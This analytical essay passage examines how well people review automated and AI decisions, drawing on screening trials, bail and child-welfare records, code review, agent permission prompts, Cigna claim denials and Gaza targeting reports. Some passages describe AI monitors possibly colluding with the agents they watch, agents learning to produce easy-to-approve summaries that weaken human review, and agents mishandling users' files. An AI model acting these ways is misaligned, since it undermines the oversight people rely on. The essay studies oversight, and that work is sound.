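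That score measures how well screeners find planted threats, which may be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About a third contained a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those projected into bags. Screeners may learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. These rates come from other tests, but they are a reason not to treat 88% as the detection rate for real threats.

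The laboratory evidence on attention is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues, whose experiments the same article summarises, tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right increased detection, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people found no more targets when test cases were inserted than when two people screened each image.

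### A reviewer's day

Suppose a benefits officer reviews 50 proposed decisions an hour for six hours, and the AI system is wrong in 1% of cases. She sees three wrong proposals a day. Her agency then mixes in fictitious claims with wrong proposals, and removes them before anyone acts on them. In the last row of the table, 30% of the proposals are wrong, the same share as in the main mammography test by Dratsch and colleagues.

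| Planted errors | Cases that day | Wrong proposals she meets | Share wrong | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 2 hours |
| 12 | 312 | 15 | 4.8% | 25 minutes |
| 124 | 424 | 127 | 30% | 4 minutes |

Adding twelve planted errors takes up about a quarter of an hour of the reviewer's time and makes wrong proposals five times as frequent. To match their frequency in the laboratory, she would have to work another two and a half hours a day. If the system were wrong in only one case in a thousand, she would meet a real error about every three days. Almost every error she saw would then be planted, so she might learn little beyond what planted errors look like.

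Suppose the 12 planted errors raise the reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 70%, so that she corrects 0.6 more real errors a day. If they also make her more suspicious, and her false-override rate rises from 1% to 2%, she wrongly overrides about three more correct decisions a day. The extra vigilance is then worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about five times as much harm as a wrong override.

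Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. In 20 working days she would see 240 of them, enough to estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within about six percentage points. She would also see about 60 real errors, but the agency would know only about the ones she caught unless someone rechecked her work.

Her detection rate alone would not show whether she was a good reviewer, because she could score 100% by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend recording false alarms as well and combining the two rates in a standard measure from signal detection theory:

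*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-override rate).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct proposals scores about 1.6. If a warning makes her catch 80% and wrongly override 20%, she scores 1.7, so she has become much more suspicious but hardly any better at telling good proposals from bad. A colleague who is more reluctant to override, catching 30% and wrongly overriding 1%, scores 1.8. A test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases would give these scores a standard error of about 0.25, too large to rank the three reliably. The agency could also test people with and without the AI system's help. If help improves their score by much less than the system's own score would predict, they may be deferring to it or making the same mistakes.

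Any such test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, and good planted errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the AI models found nearly all of them. To make harder ones, the researchers had to insert mistakes and also delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. The planted errors should also resemble the mistakes of the system in use. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches proposed by four commercial face recognition systems. They significantly reduced false matches, but the share of false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold between systems.

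The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that some airports had not sent their test results to the national database because their software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically. This limited how far the authorities could use the results to improve training.

### Sending selected cases to people

An organisation can use an AI system to decide which cases need more human attention, instead of asking people to review everything equally. The MASAI trial tested this in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

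In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that a little over one examination in ten had two readers.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Many of these are cancers that screening missed. The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues.

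| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI support was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support passed the test. The trial does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers, though some news reports suggested it does.

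The better detection at screening is statistically firmer, though harder to interpret. According to The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

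MASAI shows that radiologists can do fewer readings without measurable harm if a good system chooses which mammograms get a second reading. It doesn't show how many of the system's errors the radiologists corrected, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The trial also combined the risk scores with the marks on the images, so their separate effects remain unknown.

Selection creates a weak point where the system is confident and wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two releases of such a tool on past mammograms. The older release, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have checked the mammograms of cancers that did not get the top score. The newer release raised the share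 for screening-found cancers to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers almost unchanged.

The results may also depend on where the trial took place. The head of an Indian radiology AI company told the Press Trust of India that Sweden has standardised equipment and experienced radiologists, while image quality varies widely across Indian hospitals. England is now running a much larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

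AI companies use a much more limited form of selective review for their own agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites figures from the developer Anthropic. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Because reviewers can't catch faults in records they never receive, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change that opens a hidden way in, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Apollo Research has run such tests on automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

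### Second opinions and recorded reasons

A second reviewer helps most when she makes different mistakes from the first and doesn't know what the first one thought. Working side by side did not help the crews in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiments or the pairs in Wolfe and colleagues' search tasks. Even with two expert readers, German breast screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

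The same article describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that used an AI system as a third reader in a working screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and the system scored it separately. If the score was high enough, a consensus conference discussed the case even when both radiologists had cleared it. In the study, this worked better than ordinary double reading. The design keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement, but unlike MASAI's, it keeps two radiologists on every case.

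A second AI system can also check the first. The models that looked for planted errors in psychology papers caught surprisingly different ones, which suggests that a second model could find errors the first missed. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them.

The second system might instead write the best case against each proposal for the reviewer to read before she decides. This helps only if the objections are more convincing when the proposal is wrong. Even then, if 2% of 1,000 proposals are wrong and the objections persuade her to override 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, she corrects 12 errors and introduces 98. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims an AI system made mattered more than how many were accurate, which gives some reason to worry that objections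 will persuade her even when the proposal is correct. An objection that names one fact the reviewer can look up, such as a missing payslip, should be safer than a long argument.

Organisations can also hold reviewers accountable for their reasons. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making professional pilots accountable for their overall performance, but having to explain each decision is a more specific requirement. Lumbroso proposes that people record, for every important decision, what would have led them to decide the other way. A benefits officer might write, "Refused because her savings exceed the limit; I would have approved the claim if the second account belonged to her daughter." A colleague can then check who owns the account, but he would have nothing to check if the officer had written only "file reviewed, refusal appropriate". Lumbroso supports the proposal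 with examples from his own software projects, which he presents as illustrations rather than controlled evidence.

An agency that asks for reasons only when reviewers override the machine makes approval the easier choice. But a one-minute note on each of 300 cases would add five hours to the officer's six-hour day. The agency could instead ask her to justify a few randomly chosen decisions, including approvals, just after she makes them, and plant errors to test whether this helps her catch more of them.

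## Records of real decisions

Few organisations plant errors among real cases, so most evidence about review outside the laboratory comes from records that courts, agencies and software companies keep anyway. These records cover people doing their jobs, with real consequences, over months or years. They show what reviewers decided, but often not whether a different decision would have been better.

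### Unseen outcomes

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, the judge first sees a risk score that an algorithm calculates from facts about the defendant and the case, along with a recommendation to release or detain. She may override the recommendation. When she releases a defendant against the recommendation, the court later learns whether he turned up for trial and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody learns how a defendant she detained against the recommendation would have behaved if released.

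Directly comparing rates of misconduct (missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime) doesn't solve this problem. A judge can achieve a low rate among the people she releases just by releasing very few. A fair test has to compare her rate with the one the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants.

Researchers can run such a test where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can observe what happens when a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant a strict judge would detain. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 commit misconduct. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 152 do. Researchers know the outcome for every released defendant, so they can remove the 100 with the highest algorithmic risk scores from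 the lenient judge's 900 and count the misconduct among the rest. If 50 of those 100 committed misconduct, the other 800 account for 130 cases. Using the algorithm to choose the additional 100 detentions would therefore match the strict judge's release rate with 130 cases of misconduct instead of 152.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, found that an algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone when their release rates were equal. The study did not settle whether a judge who sees an algorithm's advice can improve on that advice.

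### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had long received risk scores and often overrode them. To estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided alone, they had to estimate how people whom judges had detained would have behaved if released. They did this by extending the trend across judges. For example, if a judge who releases 80% of low-scoring defendants sees misconduct from 10% of those released, and a judge who releases 90% sees it from 12%, extending the trend gives about 14% for a judge who releases them all. The method assumes that the trend continues, but the results were similar when they fitted the trend in other ways, and when they calculated upper and lower limits on misconduct for the defendants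 whom even the most lenient judge had detained.

Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, when release rates were held at the judges' own levels. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

A court could not have picked out that 10% by seniority, because they had about as many years of experience as the others. Their demographics and politics were also similar, and some were strict while others were lenient. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

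The skilled judges also overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that a judge has and the algorithm lacks. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' release decisions using only the facts in the original algorithm's data. The less skilled judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, as the Goldberg paradox would predict, but the skilled judges did better, which suggests that something outside the data was helping them.

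A survey of the same judges gives some idea of how the skilled ones differed from the less skilled. When deciding whether to require a cash payment for release, the skilled judges gave far more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and they read too much into an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also became much more likely to detain people with low risk scores, but this had no detectable effect on misconduct.

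Grove and Meehl advised experts to override a formula only rarely. But in this city, good and bad judges overrode at similar rates, so limiting the number of overrides would have constrained both. A court that wanted to give its best judges more freedom would first have to measure each judge's results. Few institutions have enough randomly assigned cases to do that.

Records from other fields mostly show the same pattern for the average reviewer. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. In another study they cite, most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, possibly because they know more.

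### Overrides for other reasons

By law, bail judges in that city could consider only the risk of misconduct, so a decision based on a bad prediction was simply a mistake, but sentencing has several aims. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to defendants with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants. The tool gave young people high scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because the young seem less culpable.

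That leniency may have been a judgement about what people deserve, which the score didn't measure. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record it as error. Some of the apparent inaccuracy of human overrides may therefore reflect a disagreement about aims. This can justify an override only where the law permits the other aim, and even then the override may be unwise.

Bail decisions in Kentucky show that a recommendation can affect a judge without telling her anything new. Judges there already saw risk scores when, in June 2011, the state added recommendations for lenient bail, but only for cases below a cut-off score, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). Comparing cases with and without a recommendation therefore separates its effect from that of the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright found that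 recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations made judges less likely to be blamed for mistakes, because a judge could point out that she had followed official advice if a released defendant committed a crime.

A reviewer may thus agree with a machine to protect herself, even if she has examined the case and has doubts. More training in spotting errors would not help much. It would help more if her superiors treated a well-reasoned override no more harshly than agreement when either turned out badly.

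Kentucky's judges also followed the recommendations unevenly. Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because more of the white defendants received lenient bail. An earlier version of the research traced this to judges in whiter counties following the recommendations more often, and to judges generally overriding low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. An algorithm that treated equal scores equally would have avoided this disparity, though its scores could still have been biased.

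### A faulty score in Allegheny County

None of these courts knew at the time which recommendations were wrong. In Pennsylvania, a technical fault let researchers see how staff treated scores later shown to be wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool to help its child welfare hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which sends a social worker to investigate the family. The tool estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home or receive another report about the child, and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

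The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about families. Many displayed scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and decided. The study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

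The workers used the tool but didn't always follow it. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but chose a different mix. Among the cases that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. However, they screened in only 66% of the cases the tool labelled mandatory, and only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake.

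Workers were better at catching risks that the tool had underestimated. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They investigated families who belonged in the mandatory group about equally often whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

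De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the information available to the workers. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's own records, which still held the correct values for information that had reached the tool as zeros. A worker might see a score of 6 and then find three earlier investigations in the file. The workers had time to look, and they knew how to read the records because they had been trained before the tool existed. The tool did not show the reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that listing the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

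These overrides seem to have been good. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, and for 15% of the others. But this evidence has the same gap as the bail records, because nobody investigated the families whom the hotline staff screened out. The same family history that persuaded the hotline staff could also have influenced the social workers.

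The study measured whether people recovered the score the tool would have given with the right data. It doesn't show that they could recognise a bad prediction when the score was calculated correctly, which is much harder. Correcting individual cases was also not the same as finding the fault. If an auditor had compared a few displayed scores with the underlying records, the county might have discovered the zeros sooner.

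De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences. In Allegheny County, workers corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. People evidently catch errors in one direction better than in the other, and which direction varies with the job.

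### Code review when AI writes the code

AI can multiply the number of code changes that a software team must review. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one company through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer.

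By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the target, and AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the rise in AI use | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
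| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The available measures of quality did not get worse. The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes after accepting them, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. An unnoticed security hole, for example, doesn't lead to a reversal. If fewer people read the code, they may find fewer reasons to reverse a change, so the reversal rate could depend on the review it is used to test.

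Some of the human review remained careful. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, and received about 9% more human comments, than other changes by the same author in the same month. The company's problem was mostly capacity, and the company was an unusually favourable case, with generous budgets and many new projects.

Reviewers may also become more lenient toward AI-written code as they see more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest tenth of reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming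 more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that reviewers stop looking closely after many uneventful approvals. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But comments reflect both the faults a reviewer finds and the effort she makes. If the agents' code improved during those seven months, an equally careful reviewer would approve more of it and have less to say. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates that year.

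Figures from other public projects depend heavily on what researchers count. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. But the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very prolific contributors probably account for it. Reviewers who do engage may work harder on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

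### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent also asks its user for permission while it works, for example to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its agent Claude Code approved 97% of these requests. The company was explaining why an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

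A user who approves 97% of an agent's requests may be reviewing them carefully or rubber-stamping them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the dangerous requests. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 97% is refusing mostly harmless requests and might reasonably approve more.

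To tell these users apart, an expert has to recheck a sample of both approvals and refusals and find out how many requests were dangerous. The records can also show whether people refuse more often when the stakes are higher. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends tracking whether reviewers spend less time while approving just as often, whether they disagree less as a session goes on, and whether they stop asking for information when more is at stake. None of these signs is conclusive, since an expert may recognise a safe command in a second. Tracking them is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know that their employer measures review time can inflate it by leaving a request open while they do something else.

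Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers at work might catch more of these commands. But dangerous commands may also be harder to spot in real work.

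Users can be more critical when they have something to assess. According to Anthropic, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. A user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or wants a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of changes give users the most information, while the common request to approve a single command gives them very little.

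*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the requests contained too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine and shows only the script's name, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

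Developers who review code carefully don't always review agent actions carefully. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

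*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents weaken the human review they depend on. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces information faster than she can read it, so she tires and approves more quickly. As she takes less part in the work, she loses track of what the agent is doing and becomes less able to step in when something goes wrong. Developers may then use her approvals as training data. If training rewards approval, the agent can learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to accept, which further weakens her review.

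He et al. document the growing workload, and Anthropic's test suggests that attention falls during a session. None of these records show that training on tired users' approvals has made agents harder to review, though the mechanism is plausible.

Some users may also adapt by supervising differently. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the study's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. That could be a better use of their attention,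 or they could be giving the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. Interrupting the agent also can't undo a deletion it has already made.

### What the reviewers knew

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had the clearest advantage over their system. They had heard the caller and could look up the facts the tool had lost. Those facts bore directly on the error, so a worker who read the file didn't have to be especially good at prediction to see that the score was too low.

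Bail judges also knew things that the algorithm didn't, such as how a defendant behaved in court or whether he was getting treatment for an addiction. But they had to judge what this meant for his future conduct, and most did so badly. They also never saw how the people they detained would have behaved if released. This lack of feedback matters more when a reviewer is learning to predict behaviour than when she is correcting a record.

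A developer who reviews an AI agent's code may know why a customer needs a feature, or that another team plans to replace the database next month. The agent won't have this information unless someone has written it down where the agent can find it. However, the agent may have read far more of the program than the developer has, and she can lose her advantage if she has to approve changes to parts of the product she no longer understands. Unlike a judge, she can often test a proposal before accepting it.

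Users who approve single commands are often in the weakest position, because they can't tell what a command will do. They still know what they want and which files they can't replace, but a line of code gives them no way to apply that knowledge. If users were told in the request that the command would delete 4,000 photographs with no backup, they could refuse it without understanding the code.

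## Case reports of review that failed and review that worked

A case report can describe details that statistics on thousands of decisions leave out, such as what the reviewer saw, how long she had, and what she risked by disagreeing. In two well-known cases, an American insurer's claim denials and the Israeli army's target lists in Gaza, people reportedly approved nearly everything a computer proposed. In two others, a Soviet officer disbelieved a missile warning, and the maintainer of a small software project refused malicious code written by an AI agent.

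### Claim denials at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, turned down certain small claims. Cigna used a list called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) that showed which tests and treatments it would cover for which illnesses. If a doctor ordered a test for a condition that wasn't listed for it, software marked the claim for denial. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent these claims to its medical directors to sign. The software's matching rule was much cruder than modern AI, but it gave the directors the same task of approving a computer's proposal.

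Former Cigna employees said the company's medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the two months.

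Cigna had designed the system to avoid the cost of examining claims individually. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying a small claim was often cheaper than examining it. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

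Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, so a doctor who stopped to read the files would have looked slow. ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna punished anyone for disagreeing with the software.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never have been appealed.

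Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system never denied anyone care because reviews took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Muney, however, said that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed PxDx denials. In July 2023 customers sued Cigna in California, calling PxDx an "improper scheme" to deny claims automatically, according to the political blog Crooks and Liars (2023). One customer had needed an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. These are allegations rather than findings by a court.

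Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and some of the refused tests were probably unnecessary. But if the list was good enough to decide claims on its own, Cigna could have said so and defended it. Instead, its denial letters carried a doctor's signature, which suggested to patients that a physician had considered their case.

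### Target lists in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported similar approval in a setting where mistakes killed people. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described how the army chose targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A program called Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known militants, and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

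In earlier wars, officers had cross-checked the evidence on each person before the army could target him at home. According to the officers, this changed about two weeks into the new war, after intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90% were right. From then on, officers were to treat a name on the list almost as an order and did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. One senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

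The check could catch only women marked by mistake. B. said that Lavender often went wrong when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger. If that person was male, he passed the check. The check therefore caught none of the men Lavender had marked by mistake, however skilled or careful the officer was. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

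The true error rate may be higher than 10%. A sample of several hundred gives a reasonable estimate for names chosen in the same way, but B. said that on days without enough targets, superiors "really shouted" for more and the army attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold adds people for whom the evidence is weaker, such as police officers and civil defence workers, so the army could no longer rely on the accuracy it had measured.

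Some officers defended the arrangement. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer thought that junior militants weren't worth the time it took to verify them. B. has a point, because anger distorts judgement and formulas often predict better than experts. That is a reason to use the score as evidence, but officers still needed to find out who was holding the phone. The score also couldn't determine whether a strike was justified. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and usually bombed these men at home with their families. The officers therefore applied a general limit to the decision that most needed moral judgement, instead of weighing each case.

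The Israeli army rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. But +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The footage is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, though it doesn't establish how officers used Lavender in the war.

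Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the army was describing how its staff should use the tools, while the officers described what they did. He points out that the army doesn't explicitly deny that analysts took 20 seconds. As further evidence of haste, he calculates that the air force struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of the war, when he thinks perhaps ten military lawyers were available at a time to check them. However, those strikes came before the army is said to have given its general approval for Lavender, and each target could still have had about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. A former military lawyer replied to the article that legal review of every target is good practice but not always possible.

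Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist writing in the London Review of Books, says her own sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while others described the list growing for weeks after that.

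### Who may require human control

According to the officers, a person approved every target on Lavender's list, so a rule that only humans may authorise a strike would have changed little. Pope Leo XIV's demand for effective and self-aware human control is stricter, but someone must be able to enforce it.

In early 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to remove terms from its contract with the US Department of Defense that barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier setting limits on military operations. It then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

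Both sides had a point, because an elected government is answerable for its wars in a way that a company isn't, and a developer may know more than the government about where its model fails. A supplier can refuse to sell something it considers unsafe, but the government can look for another supplier, so a contract is an unreliable way to guarantee human control. The restriction on autonomous weapons might not have excluded a system like Lavender, because an officer approved each name.

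### A missile warning in 1983

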